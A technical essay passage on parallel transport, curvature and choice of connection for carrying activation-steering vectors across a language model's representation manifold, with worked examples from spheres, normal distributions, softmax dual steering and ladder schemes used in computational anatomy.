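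On a sphere of radius r, the formula gives a rotation by δa δb/r² when the sides are perpendicular. Transport around a square loop with sides of 0.1 on the unit sphere rotates a vector by about 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees. Doubling the sides quadruples the rotation. Path dependence can therefore be negligible for nearby activations and serious for distant ones on the same manifold.

On a two-dimensional surface, the turn around a large loop is the sum of the turns around the small loops that fill it. Neighbouring small loops run along their shared edge in opposite directions, so its contributions cancel and only the outer boundary remains. The total turn is therefore the sum of curvature times area over everything inside the large loop, which is why the calculation for the triangle worked. In higher dimensions the turns cannot simply be added, because the result of combining rotations in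 different planes can depend on their order.

According to *Fibre bundles, connections, general relativity, and Einstein-Cartan theory* (2011), the difference between two routes is always a rotation when the connection preserves lengths. This rotation may change a particular vector only slightly, or not at all, even on a highly curved manifold. On a sphere of any dimension, a small loop rotates only the part of a vector that lies in the plane of A and B. The sphere in SphericalSteer has 4,095 dimensions, and a randomly chosen unit vector has a component of only about 0.022 in any given plane. Carrying it around a triangle like the one above, on a two-dimensional sphere inside the large one, would typically turn it by less than two degrees. A steering direction isn't random, however, and may lie much closer to the plane of the loop if the loop changes related concepts.

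The size of the curvature tensor is a practical difficulty. For the Levi-Civita connection in n dimensions, it has n²(n² − 1)/12 independent entries, which is 1 for a surface, 20 for a four-dimensional manifold and 825 for a ten-dimensional one. These entries, like sectional curvatures, are very sensitive to errors in the fitted metric. Transporting a few chosen vectors around a few loops is much less work, but it tests correspondingly less of the curvature.

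### Bending without holonomy

A cylinder of radius 1 touches the unit sphere along the equator, and the two surfaces have the same tangent planes there, so transport along the equator gives the same vectors on both. The east-pointing vector is (0, 1, 0) at longitude 0, (−1, 0, 0) at 90 degrees and (0, −1, 0) at 180 degrees. On the cylinder, which is intrinsically flat like the roll of paper, only the vector's coordinates in the surrounding space change. A vector carried around any small loop on the cylinder, or all the way around it, comes back unchanged.

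Evidence of holonomy therefore has to come from comparing transport along two routes to the same point, or from transport around a closed loop. Differences between steering vectors at different places are not enough, even if they are large and real. Successful transport along a single path is not enough either, because transport along the equator gives the same result on a flat surface as on a curved one.

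The curvature tensor also shows that a curve has no intrinsic curvature. In one dimension, A and B must lie along the same line, so the tensor has no independent entries.

On the loop of weekdays, the tangent space at each day is a line with two directions, towards later days and towards earlier ones. If the vector for "one day later" at Monday is carried to Thursday, it points towards Friday whether it goes through Tuesday and Wednesday or through Sunday, Saturday and Friday. On a perfect circle with evenly spaced days, the vector turns by 154 degrees in the surrounding plane on the first route and by 206 degrees in the opposite sense on the second. The two angles add up to a full turn, so the final direction is the same.

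Transport thus gives the right direction where a fixed vector does not, but it isn't really needed, because one could compute the tangent at Thursday directly from the loop. The transported step may also have the wrong length. If Monday and Tuesday are further apart on the real loop than Thursday and Friday, it will overshoot Friday.

Path dependence for a tangent direction requires at least two dimensions of variation, and even two may not be enough. Suppose a model represented the weekday on one loop and the month on another, in orthogonal subspaces, and added the two together. The resulting activations would form a torus, the product of two circles, with no intrinsic curvature. Transporting the "one day later" direction from one point to another would then give the same result along every route through the days and months. For the result to depend on the route, the two concepts would have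 to interact, for example if the weekday loop were larger in some months than in others.

A difference of means can also have a part perpendicular to the manifold, which needs its own transport rule. Suppose one applies the projection rule to the planes perpendicular to a closed curve in three-dimensional space. By the formula for such planes in *Topological insulators and geometry of vector bundles*, the holonomy is the solid angle that the curve's tangent direction encloses as it moves along the loop. For a loop in a flat plane, this is half a sphere, or one complete turn, so the perpendicular part returns unchanged. A loop that weaves through a third dimension, like the one Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley found for weekdays, could return the perpendicular part of a steering vector at a different angle. The lack of ambiguity on a curve is therefore guaranteed only for tangent vectors,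 and a steering method that transports the whole vector can't rely on it.

### Holes and the flatness theorem

A paper disc with a quarter cut out forms a cone when its two straight edges are glued together. The cone is curved only at its tip. A vector carried once around the tip comes back turned by 90 degrees, the angle of the missing piece, whatever the size or shape of the loop. A loop that doesn't go around the tip leaves the vector unchanged. Cutting off the tip leaves a surface with no curvature anywhere, but carrying a vector once around the hole still turns it by 90 degrees, because the paper along the loop hasn't changed.

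The hole makes this holonomy possible but doesn't guarantee it. The cylinder also has loops that can't be shrunk to a point, but transport around them leaves every vector unchanged. On a flat surface, the result depends only on how a loop winds around the holes, so stretching or shifting the loop without crossing a hole makes no difference. *Geometry of the triangle equation on two-manifolds* proves a version of this for surfaces divided into triangles, where transport goes from one triangle to its neighbour. This is closer to the practical setting, where a researcher has a finite set of activations with links between nearby ones.

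Finite data also have gaps, which can act like the cone's missing tip. A cone with a rounded tip has ordinary curvature spread over a small cap, but loops further down turn vectors by the same amount as on a sharp cone. If the sample contains no activations from the cap, every part of the manifold that the researcher can examine is flat, yet a loop around the gap has holonomy. Finding this holonomy would not establish that the manifold is curved along the loop. The curvature may lie in the gap, or the model may never produce activations there, in which case the manifold may have a hole.

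A region is *simply connected* if it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A disc is simply connected unless it has a hole in it. Parallel transport on a simply connected region is independent of the path exactly when the curvature tensor is zero everywhere in the region (the flatness theorem).

The small-loop formula proves one half of the theorem. If the curvature is not zero at some point, some small loop there changes some vector, so the two ways around that loop give different results. For the other half, suppose the curvature is zero everywhere and two routes join the same points. Because the region is simply connected, one can slide the first route to the second across one tiny patch at a time. Each patch has no holonomy, so the result stays the same at every step and the two routes agree. On the cone without its tip, this argument fails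 for routes on opposite sides of the hole because one cannot slide a route across the missing tip.

*Lecture Notes on General Relativity* shows that where the curvature is zero, one can choose coordinates in which the metric is constant. The connection coefficients then vanish, and a transported vector keeps the same components everywhere. For steering, transport over a flat, simply connected region is therefore equivalent to flattening the manifold and using one fixed vector in the flattened coordinates, though it may be a convenient way to do this. Where the curvature isn't zero, no such coordinates exist, and transport does something a fixed vector can't. But the direction it assigns to a point then depends on the path, which must also be specified.

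How much the choice of route matters depends on how far apart the resulting directions are. If two reasonable routes give directions half a degree apart, the choice is unlikely to matter, especially since steering vectors that point in clearly different directions sometimes work about equally well. If the directions are 90 degrees apart, choosing one route requires a reason beyond the geometry.

### Optimal transport and maps between layers

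Despite the similar name, *optimal transport* is a different problem from parallel transport. It is the problem of rearranging one distribution into another, such as activations without some behaviour into activations with it, at the lowest total cost, given a cost for moving each point. Parallel transport takes a vector and a path and determines which vector to use at the end of the path. An optimal transport plan may well move different activations in different directions, so it can serve as a steering method that varies from place to place. But it doesn't obtain one of these directions by carrying another along a path, and it needs no connection.

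A network also converts vectors at one layer into vectors at a later layer, since a small change to an activation at the first causes a change at the second. The Jacobian, which is the matrix of first derivatives of the map between the two layers, performs this conversion. Shao and colleagues use a Jacobian in this way to convert directions in an image generator's compressed coordinates into directions on its manifold of images. The conversion depends on the network's weights and the activation where the Jacobian is evaluated, not on a choice of path, and it can stretch vectors or change the angles between them. Parallel transport instead moves a vector between two activations at the same layer.

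Parallel transport and mapping a direction to a later layer generally don't commute. Suppose a researcher transports a direction from activation x to activation y at layer 13, then uses the Jacobian at y to find the resulting change at layer 20. Using the Jacobian at x first and then transporting the result along the corresponding path at layer 20 may give a different vector. The two results agree if the map between the layers preserves lengths on the manifold, but there is no particular reason to expect ordinary network layers to preserve them. The outcome of transport therefore depends on the layer as well as the path. Whether two edits made in different orders leave the activation in the same place is a separate question.

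## Choosing the rule of transport

The calculations on the sphere used the Levi-Civita connection, which is one of many. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (Nielsen, 2018) presents the metric and the connection as independent structures. In n dimensions a connection consists of n³ functions, the coefficients Γ, and any smooth choice of these functions is valid. A language model's weights don't determine which connection to use, because they determine how an activation turns into an output, and nothing in that computation moves a tangent vector from one activation to another at the same layer. Anyone who transports a steering vector therefore has to choose a rule, and reasonable rules can give very different results.

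### Translation, torsion and the Levi-Civita connection

The simplest rule is translation, which leaves the vector's components unchanged. Its coefficients Γ are all zero in activation coordinates. Translation doesn't depend on the route and preserves ordinary lengths and angles, but the vector generally doesn't stay tangent to the manifold, as in the equator example.

The Levi-Civita connection keeps the vector tangent. Of all the connections on the manifold that preserve lengths and angles, it is the one without *torsion*, which measures whether small parallelograms close. Suppose A and B are two short steps from the same point. One walker takes step A and then step B, after carrying B along A. Another takes B first and then A, after carrying A along B. Without torsion, they end up at the same place, apart from an error much smaller than the product of the two step lengths. If A and B are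 vector fields, the formula is

T(A, B) = ∇_A B − ∇_B A − [A, B],

where ∇_A B is the covariant derivative of B in the direction A. The Lie bracket [A, B] measures how far apart two walkers end up if they follow the fields A and B themselves in opposite orders.

Compass directions define a connection with torsion. Under this rule, a vector on the earth's surface counts as unchanged if it keeps its length and compass bearing. The rule preserves lengths and angles, and away from the poles its result doesn't depend on the route. But someone who starts at 45 degrees north and walks 100 km north, then 100 km east, finishes about 1.6 km further east than someone who walks 100 km east, then 100 km north, because the circles of latitude shrink towards the pole.

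The two conditions leave no freedom in Γ. If gᵢⱼ are the entries of the metric, preserving lengths and angles means

∂ₖgᵢⱼ = Σ (Γˡₖᵢ gₗⱼ + Γˡₖⱼ gᵢₗ),

with the sum over l. Write this equation three times with the indices i, j and k rotated, add two of the versions and subtract the third. Without torsion, Γ is symmetric in its lower indices, so most terms cancel and the rest give

Γᵏᵢⱼ = ½ Σ gᵏˡ (∂ᵢgⱼₗ + ∂ⱼgᵢₗ − ∂ₗgᵢⱼ),

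where gᵏˡ are the entries of the inverse matrix. Choosing a Levi-Civita connection therefore amounts to choosing a metric.

The metric that a manifold inherits from activation space depends on the choice of activation coordinates. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that a model's behaviour doesn't single out any such coordinates. One can apply an invertible linear map to the activations at some layer and undo it in the computation that follows without changing any output. Translation is unaffected, since points and vectors go through the same map, but the inherited metric changes. For example, stretching the unit sphere to twice its height changes its intrinsic curvature from 1 everywhere to 4 at the poles and 1/4 on the equator. Parallel transport around a small loop at a pole then turns a vector four times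 as far as before, although the network behaves identically.

This also weakens the case for treating activations as points on a sphere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* justifies the sphere on the grounds that the lengths of activations at a given layer vary little from input to input. But this depends on the coordinates training happened to produce, and a linear change of coordinates could make the lengths vary much more without changing what the model does.

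### A metric from the model's outputs

According to *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, there is no canonical metric on activations, but there is a canonical way to construct one. One picks a space in which distances already mean something and measures a small change to the activation by the change it causes there. The result is a pullback metric. For a language model, the obvious space is the set of next-token distributions with the *Fisher metric*. If the probability p_y of each token y changes by a small amount δp_y, the squared length of the change is

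Σ (δp_y)² / p_y.

Under the Fisher metric, a change of one percentage point counts for more on a rare token than on a common one. For small changes, the squared length is about twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to an overall scale, whose distances don't change when irrelevant detail is added, such as splitting a token into two versions and choosing between them by coin toss.

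The Fisher metric is intrinsically curved when there are more than two tokens. With three tokens, the possible distributions form one eighth of a sphere of radius 2. This region has the same shape as the triangle with three right angles, at twice the size, so Levi-Civita transport around its edge has the same holonomy.

To pull the metric back to an earlier layer, let J be the Jacobian from that layer to the final one, and let H be the matrix of the Fisher metric at the final layer. Then

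G = JᵀHJ and KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

for a small change δ to the activation. Picozzi compared this prediction with the actual change in output in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, so the metric is accurate for small pushes.

With this metric, transport does not depend on the layer. The map from one layer to a later one preserves pulled-back lengths by construction, so it commutes with transport. However, this requires every direction along the manifold to affect the output. A direction with no effect has length zero, so G has no inverse and the formula for Γ cannot be used.

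In the full activation space, this is close to the normal situation. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated G exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 numbers per activation. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter to the output, was between 2% and 17% of 768, depending on the layer. The usual repair is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* treats this addition as a structural part of the metric and not just a numerical convenience. But adding the identity matrix makes the result depend on the arbitrary activation coordinates again. When Picozzi changed the coordinates but kept the identity matrix, the calculated steering direction changed substantially. On a low-dimensional manifold where every direction affects the output, no repair is necessary.

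*FishBack* describes the pulled-back metric as strongly non-Euclidean because G differed by more than 97% from the nearest multiple of the identity at every layer studied in GPT-2 Small. This difference shows that some directions affect the output far more than others, but it doesn't show intrinsic curvature. If G were the same at every activation, the metric would be flat and there would be no holonomy, even if G were far from a multiple of the identity.

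The steering results support the metric but do not test any rule of transport. *FishBack* searches for the direction that changes a concept by a given amount while changing the output as little as possible, and recalculates it as the activation moves. Replacing G with the identity matrix increased the unwanted change in output by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small. The factor was 1.79 at the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and 2.45 at those of Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in those two models, the difference was not significant.

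Picozzi achieved a similar benefit with a fixed vector. The method averages G over four reference prompts, computes one update from four other prompts and adds it unchanged to the activations of eight new prompts. The update moved the new prompts in the intended direction on average in all 24 settings tested. It disturbed the model's continuations of the reference prompts about three to six times less than an update computed with the ordinary metric. An averaged metric is the same everywhere and therefore flat, so at least part of the gain from measuring in outputs does not require curvature or transport.

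### Three properties that exclude each other

On a curved manifold it would be convenient to have a connection that is flat, preserves lengths and angles, and has no torsion. Such a connection exists only if the metric is flat. To see why, suppose a connection has all three properties, and carry a set of perpendicular unit vectors from one point to every point nearby. Because the connection is flat, the routes don't matter, and the carried vectors form well-defined fields e₁, …, eₙ whose covariant derivatives are zero. Because it preserves lengths and angles, they are perpendicular unit vectors everywhere. Without torsion,

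[eᵢ, eⱼ] = ∇ᵢeⱼ − ∇ⱼeᵢ = 0,

where ∇ᵢ is the covariant derivative along eᵢ. Moving along one field and then another therefore leads to the same point in either order. The distances moved along the fields can then serve as coordinates, and in these coordinates the metric is the identity matrix everywhere. So the metric was flat to begin with.

The Levi-Civita connection gives up flatness, and its transport depends on the path.

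The compass rule has torsion. Its straightest paths are lines of constant bearing, which are generally not the shortest. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference directions. Measuring bearings from the direction of Paris instead of north would give a different rule that is also flat and preserves lengths. A rule that keeps a vector's components fixed in local frames chosen at each activation is arbitrary in the same way.

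If transport does not preserve lengths, a steering vector's strength, as measured by the metric, changes along the path, so a strength tuned at one activation may be too large or too small at another. Information geometry, the study of spaces of probability distributions, has two well-known connections that do not preserve lengths.

### Exponential and mixture transport

Exponential transport carries a change in the logarithms of the probabilities. *Dual Connections in Nonparametric Classical Information Geometry* explains that this transport only subtracts a constant from the change, so that its average under the new distribution is zero and the probabilities still add up to 1. Mixture transport carries the change in the probabilities. In a family of distributions with only a few parameters, it carries the changes in certain averages instead.

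Neither rule preserves lengths by itself, but the two do so as a pair. If one vector undergoes exponential transport and another undergoes mixture transport along the same path, their inner product under the Fisher metric stays constant. The coefficients of the two connections also average to those of the Levi-Civita connection, and one can mix them in other proportions:

Γ(c) = ½(1 + c) Γ(exponential) + ½(1 − c) Γ(mixture).

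Setting c to 0 gives the Levi-Civita connection. According to Nielsen, the invariance that singles out the Fisher metric allows every connection in this family. Choosing that metric to measure changes in output therefore doesn't determine how to transport a steering direction.

Both connections are flat on the set of all distributions over a fixed list of outcomes and on *exponential families*, in which the logarithm of each probability is linear in suitable parameters, apart from a fixed term and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A representation manifold may produce only a curved subset of such a family. Transport then requires projecting vectors back onto that subset, and the result can depend on the path.

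### The normal distributions

The normal distributions form an exponential family, with two parameters, the mean m and the standard deviation s. Costa, Santos and Strapasson (2012), in *Fisher information distance*, give its Fisher metric as

(dm² + 2 ds²) / s².

A given shift of the mean is twice as long at s = 50 as at s = 100, since it is easier to detect when the distribution is narrow. The intrinsic curvature is −1/2 everywhere. Because it is negative, a vector carried anticlockwise around a loop turns clockwise.

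Consider the loop that takes m from 300 to 700 at s = 50, raises s to 100, takes m back to 300 and lowers s to 50 again. (The means are the range that Sarfati and colleagues used with Llama.) The metric gives a small rectangle dm by ds the area √2 dm ds/s², so the area inside the loop is

√2 × 400 × (1/50 − 1/100) = 5.66.

Multiplying by 1/2 gives a turn of 2.83 radians, or 162 degrees. A vector that starts as "raise m by 1" comes back nearly reversed, as "lower m by 0.95 and lower s by 0.22". If a model's outputs were exactly normal, transport with the pullback metric would have this holonomy even if the corresponding sheet of activations were flat.

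Exponential transport preserves a vector's changes in the natural parameters, m/s² and −1/(2s²). At the point (m, s) = (0, 1), the vector "raise m by 1, keep s" changes these by 1 and 0. At (2, 1), the only vector with the same changes is again "raise m by 1, keep s", so this is the result of transporting it there.

Mixture transport preserves the changes in the expectation parameters, m and m² + s², which are the averages of x and x². At the start, these changes are also 1 and 0. At (2, 1), a small step (dm, ds) changes the average of x² by 4 dm + 2 ds. Since dm is 1 and this change must be 0, ds is −2.

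By the formula for Γ, Levi-Civita transport along a line of constant s turns a vector clockwise by 1/(√2 s) radians per unit of m. From m = 0 to m = 2 at s = 1, the vector turns by 1.41 radians, or 81 degrees. The shortest path between the same two points is an arc of an ellipse that rises to s = 1.22, and transport along it turns the vector by 1.23 radians, or 71 degrees.

| Rule | Change in m | Change in s | Length under the Fisher metric |
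|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Levi-Civita, along s = 1 | 0.16 | −0.70 | 1 |
| Levi-Civita, along the shortest path | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1 |

These are rates of change, so a mixture step one tenth as large raises m by 0.1 and lowers s from 1 to 0.8. The mixture vector and the last vector in the table are parallel only because of the chosen distance of 2. Over a distance of 1, they turn by 55 and 39 degrees respectively.

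The two flat rules, exponential and mixture transport, are independent of the path, but their results at (2, 1) are 71 degrees apart under the Fisher metric. The original vector at (0, 1) raises m while keeping s fixed and, at least for small steps, the average of x² fixed too. At (2, 1), raising m cannot keep both fixed, so exponential transport preserves s while mixture transport preserves the average of x². The choice between them depends on which the person steering intended to hold fixed, and only that person can know this.

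For nearby points, the choice of rule matters more than the choice of path. After a move from m = 300 to m = 320 at s = 100, the exponential and mixture results differ by 16 degrees. The Levi-Civita holonomy around a loop with m between 300 and 320 and s between 100 and 110 is only 0.7 degrees. In general, the difference between two rules grows in proportion to distance, while the difference between two paths grows with the area between them.

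### Dual steering

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, apply this geometry to the last step of a language model. The final activation λ gives token y the probability

P(y) = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)),

where γ_y is the token's output vector and A(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential family with λ as its natural parameters. Plain translation of a vector at the final layer is therefore the same as exponential transport. Mixture transport instead preserves the change in φ, the average of the output vectors weighted by their probabilities. A small change δλ changes φ by Cδλ, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current probabilities. C is also the Fisher metric at this layer.

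Now suppose that a linear probe β reads a two-way concept, such as male or female, from λ. The probability of "female" then depends only on β·λ. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to λ. Park and colleagues object that this treats β, which serves to read the concept, as if it were a displacement of the activation. Their method, *dual steering*, adds β to φ instead:

φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

This follows from a minimisation. Let λ₀ be the starting activation, and look for the λ that has a given value of β·λ and changes the output as little as possible. The KL divergence to minimise is

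KL = A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀).

Its gradient is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), because the gradient of A is φ. At a minimum on the plane where β·λ is fixed, this gradient is perpendicular to the plane, so it is a multiple of β.

To show that off-target concepts also change as little as possible, Park and colleagues group the tokens into pairs that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", and leave the other tokens unpaired. If the concept has the same odds within every pair, the KL divergence splits into a concept part and an off-target part. The concept part is constant on the plane, so minimising the total minimises the off-target part. The proof requires the probe to be exact everywhere on the plane.

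A toy model with three tokens and two numbers per activation shows the effect of transport. The output vectors are (−1, 1) for "father", (1, 1) for "mother" and (0, 0) for "friend". The probe uses only the first number, so β points along (1, 0). Steering starts at λ = (−2, 0) and is halfway when "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
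| Halfway, adding β to λ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Halfway, dual steering | 44.1% | 44.1% | 11.7% |
| Halfway, first dual direction held fixed in λ | 46.6% | 46.6% | 6.8% |

Adding β to λ moves a lot of probability to "friend". Dual steering changes only the first number of φ, the probability of "mother" minus that of "father". The second number, the sum of these two probabilities, stays fixed, so "friend" stays at 11.7%. In the coordinates of λ, the dual direction starts 44 degrees to one side of β and has turned to 44 degrees on the other side by the time "father" and "mother" have swapped probabilities. The last row starts with the same vector as dual steering but carries it by exponential transport instead of mixture transport, and "friend" loses probability.

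The experiments used Gemma-3-4B and the image-and-text model MetaCLIP-2. For Gemma, Park and colleagues took final activations from 10,000 web texts and steered verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and English words towards French. They collected more than 300 token pairs. They then kept contexts in which the three most likely tokens belonged to one side of these pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. As steering made the target concept more likely, they measured the total probability of the pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution and shifts in its ranking. Dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution better than adding β to λ. In one MetaCLIP-2 example, steering from "cat" to "dog" by adding β to λ temporarily made a picture of both animals the top result. Dual steering avoided this.

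Ordinary steering did well in some cases where β was the difference between the mean activations for the two sides of a concept. Adding β to λ kept the total probability of the pairs stable for several concepts, and the off-target KL divergence stayed low, though the ranking of off-target tokens could still shift a lot. This difference of means is the usual steering vector. It is already a displacement in λ, so the objection to adding a probe applies less strongly to it.

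The experiments also departed from the theory. C is often nearly singular because the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so Park and colleagues added 0.005 times the identity matrix to C before inverting it. As a result, the first steps of dual steering didn't point exactly along β in φ. The probe was inexact too. At the same probe reading, dual-steered activations typically gave the target concept a lower probability than natural ones did. Dual steering still preserved off-target concepts better, so its advantage doesn't depend on the theorem's assumptions holding exactly.

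The comparison confounds the choice of transport rule with the choice of starting vector, because adding β to λ and adding it to φ already give different directions at the first step. Running the experiment from the last row of the toy table on Gemma would separate the two effects.

A clear win for mixture transport in that test would apply only to off-target concepts that are probabilities or other averages. If the goal is instead to raise the mean of a normal distribution and keep its standard deviation fixed, exponential transport is the rule that does this. The results also concern the final layer, whereas researchers usually steer at earlier ones. Adding a fixed steering vector at layer 13 no longer amounts to exponential transport, and generally follows neither of the two flat rules, because the layers between there and the final one can bend straight lines.

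## How computational anatomy carries changes from one subject to another

Researchers in medical imaging have used parallel transport since at least 2007 to compare how organs change in different people. Two scans of a patient's brain, taken a year apart, show where tissue has shrunk and where fluid-filled spaces have grown. Averaging these changes over many patients could show what Alzheimer's disease typically does to the brain. But each patient starts with a different anatomy, so a one-millimetre shift to the left at a given position may be in the hippocampus of one patient and in a neighbouring structure of another.

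Computational anatomy, the field that models how organs vary, treats each person's organ as a deformation of a reference image called the *template*. A person's anatomy is a point in a curved space, and its change over a year is a tangent vector at that point. A group study has to bring these vectors to the template before averaging them. Lorenzi and Pennec (2014), in *Discrete Ladders for Parallel Transport in Transformation Groups with an Affine Connection*, point out that there is generally no way to match all the tangent spaces so that carrying a vector directly from one anatomy to another gives the same result as carrying it through a third. They therefore use a connection and accept that the result depends on the path. Huckemann (2010), in *Dynamic Shape Analysis and Comparison of Leaf Growth*, treats transport along a geodesic as the natural way to measure whether two different shapes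 undergo "the same" deformation.

This problem is nearly the same as steering, where the anatomy corresponds to the activation and the yearly change corresponds to the local steering direction. The main difference is that anatomists carry many measured vectors to one point, while steering requires carrying one vector to many points.

### Landmarks and smooth deformations

The simplest shape spaces describe an object by a few marked points, or landmarks. Guigui, Maignant and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel Transport on Kendall Shape Spaces*, define a shape as what is left of the landmarks after removing position, size and rotation. For k landmarks in m dimensions, subtracting the centre from every landmark and dividing by the overall size gives a point on a sphere of dimension m(k − 1) − 1. Two points on this sphere represent the same shape if rotating the landmarks turns one into the other.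 For triangles in the plane, the resulting shape space is an ordinary sphere of radius 1/2.

Geodesics in a Kendall space are easy to compute. One rotates the second set of landmarks to match the first as closely as possible (Procrustes alignment), then follows a great circle on the large sphere. Parallel transport is harder because a vector carried along that great circle can acquire a part that only rotates the landmarks, and removing this part at the end doesn't generally give the correct result.

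A brain scan has about a million volume elements (voxels) and few obvious landmarks, so researchers usually compare whole scans using *diffeomorphisms*. These are smooth deformations with smooth inverses, which can stretch tissue but can't tear or fold it. You generate one by letting every point of the image move along a smooth velocity field for one unit of time. The widely used LDDMM framework (large deformation diffeomorphic metric mapping) lets the field change along the way and uses a metric that penalizes rough fields. A simpler framework keeps the field constant in time, so one field v encodes the whole deformation exp(v). Finding the deformation that best aligns two images is called *registration*, and it serves as the logarithm map.

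### Schild's ladder

In both kinds of space, researchers can compute geodesics more easily than they can solve the transport equation. Ladder methods exploit this by building the transported vector out of geodesics alone. The physicist Alfred Schild presented the oldest one in 1970. To carry a vector v from p to a nearby point q, Schild's ladder goes through four steps:

1. Find the tip of the vector, p′ = Exp(p, v).
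2. Find the midpoint of the geodesic from p′ to q, m = Exp(p′, ½ Log(p′, q)).
3. Go from p to m and then the same distance again, to z = Exp(p, 2 Log(p, m)).
4. Return the vector Log(q, z).

In flat space, the points p, p′, z and q are the corners of a parallelogram whose diagonals cross at m, so the vector from q to z equals v. On a curved surface, the parallelogram is only approximate. For a longer path, one divides it into short pieces and builds one parallelogram, or rung, on each.

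The construction works directly on images. In *Detection of Conversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Disease*, the corners are a patient's first scan, the patient's follow-up scan and the template. The researchers register the template to the follow-up scan and take the image halfway between them. They then register the first scan to the halfway image and apply that deformation for twice as long. The result is an artificial follow-up scan that shows the template as if it had aged the way the patient did.

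Guigui and Pennec (2020), in *Numerical Accuracy of Ladder Schemes for Parallel Transport on Manifolds*, worked out the error of a single rung. If w is the step from p to q, the error is approximately

½ R(w, v)v,

where R is the curvature tensor. Apart from its sign, R(w, v)v is the change in v after a trip around the small loop spanned by w and v, so one rung is wrong by about half the holonomy of its own parallelogram.

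The error in each step is proportional to the length of the step and to the square of the length of the vector. Dividing the path into n steps makes each error n times smaller, but there are n of them, so the total doesn't shrink to zero as n grows. Guigui and Pennec therefore shrink the vector as well. They divide v by n² before applying the ladder and multiply the result by n² at the end. The total error then falls in proportion to 1/n², so doubling the number of steps cuts it to a quarter.

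### The pole ladder

Lorenzi and Pennec (2013), in *Efficient Parallel Transport of Deformations in Time Series of Images*, introduced a simpler construction, the pole ladder, in which the path itself is one of the parallelogram's diagonals:

1. Find the tip p′ = Exp(p, v) and the midpoint of the path, m = Exp(p, ½ Log(p, q)).
2. Go from p′ to m and then the same distance again, to z = Exp(m, −Log(m, p′)).
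3. Return the vector −Log(q, z).

In flat space z is q − v, which is why the last step has a minus sign. When there are several rungs, each requires only one logarithm and one exponential, because the tip z of one rung is the starting tip of the next. The sign flips with every rung and is corrected at the end.

For example, at p = (1, 0, 0) on the unit sphere, the vector v = (0, 0.3, 0.4) points 0.3 east and 0.4 north and has length 0.5. Exact transport along the quarter of the equator from p to q = (0, 1, 0) keeps the east and north components the same. East at q is (−1, 0, 0), so the transported vector is (−0.3, 0, 0.4).

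| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Midpoint m | (0.707, 0.707, 0) |
| Tip p′ | (0.878, 0.288, 0.384) |
| Opposite point z | (0.288, 0.878, −0.384) |
| Log(q, z) | (0.3, 0, −0.4) |
| Result, −Log(q, z) | (−0.3, 0, 0.4) |

Moving a point through m and the same distance beyond it is the same as giving the sphere a half-turn about m. This swaps the point's first two coordinates and negates the third, which gives z. The angle between q and z has a cosine of 0.878, so the angle is 0.5 radians, and the logarithm formula gives the last two rows. The result is exact even though the single rung covers a quarter of the equator.

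One rung of Schild's ladder on the same path gives (−0.419, 0, 0.273), which has the right length but points 20 degrees too far east. If the vector stays at full size, adding more rungs only brings the error down towards 16 degrees. With ten rungs and the vector shrunk to a hundredth of its size, the error is about 0.2 degrees.

### When one step is exact

The pole ladder works here because a half-turn about any point leaves the sphere's geometry unchanged. Spaces with this property are called *symmetric spaces*. More precisely, let s_m be the map that sends each point along the geodesic through m to the point the same distance beyond m. A space is symmetric if s_m preserves the connection for every m.

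Pennec uses this map to prove that the pole ladder is exact. Suppose we carry a vector from p to q by parallel transport and apply s_m to it at every point of the path. Since s_m preserves the connection, the new vectors are also parallel along the path. At m, the map reverses every tangent vector, so the new vector there is the negative of the old one, and the same must hold along the whole path. This means s_m sends the vector at p to minus the transported vector at q. It also sends the geodesic from p to p′ to the geodesic from q to z, so z lies in the direction opposite to the transported vector, and reversing Log(q, z) gives the exact result. The only exceptions are points so far apart that the shortest geodesic between them isn't unique.

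The surface of normal distributions with the Fisher metric has the same curvature everywhere, so it is symmetric and the pole ladder is exact there too. In other spaces, the error depends on how quickly the curvature changes. Pennec showed that a single rung is accurate to third order. The leading error is of fourth order in the lengths of the vector and the step taken together, and every fourth-order term contains a derivative of the curvature. When the path is divided into n pieces, the error on each piece relative to the vector's length is proportional to 1/n³, and the total error is proportional to 1/n².

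Guigui and colleagues checked this rate on random computer-generated shapes in Kendall spaces with four or six landmarks in three dimensions, using between 10 and 1,000 steps. The pole ladder converged quadratically, as predicted, while an earlier method that solves the transport equation in simple steps converged only linearly. Guigui and Pennec proved that the quadratic rate holds even when each geodesic is approximated with one step of a standard fourth-order equation solver.

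Another option, the *fanning scheme*, follows two geodesics that start from the same point in slightly different directions and measures how they spread apart. It converges linearly, but *Parallel transport in shape analysis* (2017) reports a relative error below 1% with only 25 steps on a space of deformations. This was accurate enough to predict how the structures of an individual brain would change.

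Torsion has no effect on geodesics, so an algorithm that uses only geodesics always approximates torsion-free transport. Improving its numerical accuracy therefore doesn't settle which connection to use. With deformations, for example, one can carry a small change by composing it with a fixed deformation on the left or on the right. Lorenzi and Pennec describe the connection for each. Both connections are flat and have torsion, and their average is curved and has no torsion. All three have the same geodesics but transport vectors differently, and the ladders approximate transport under the average.

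### Brains, hearts and the quantity to preserve

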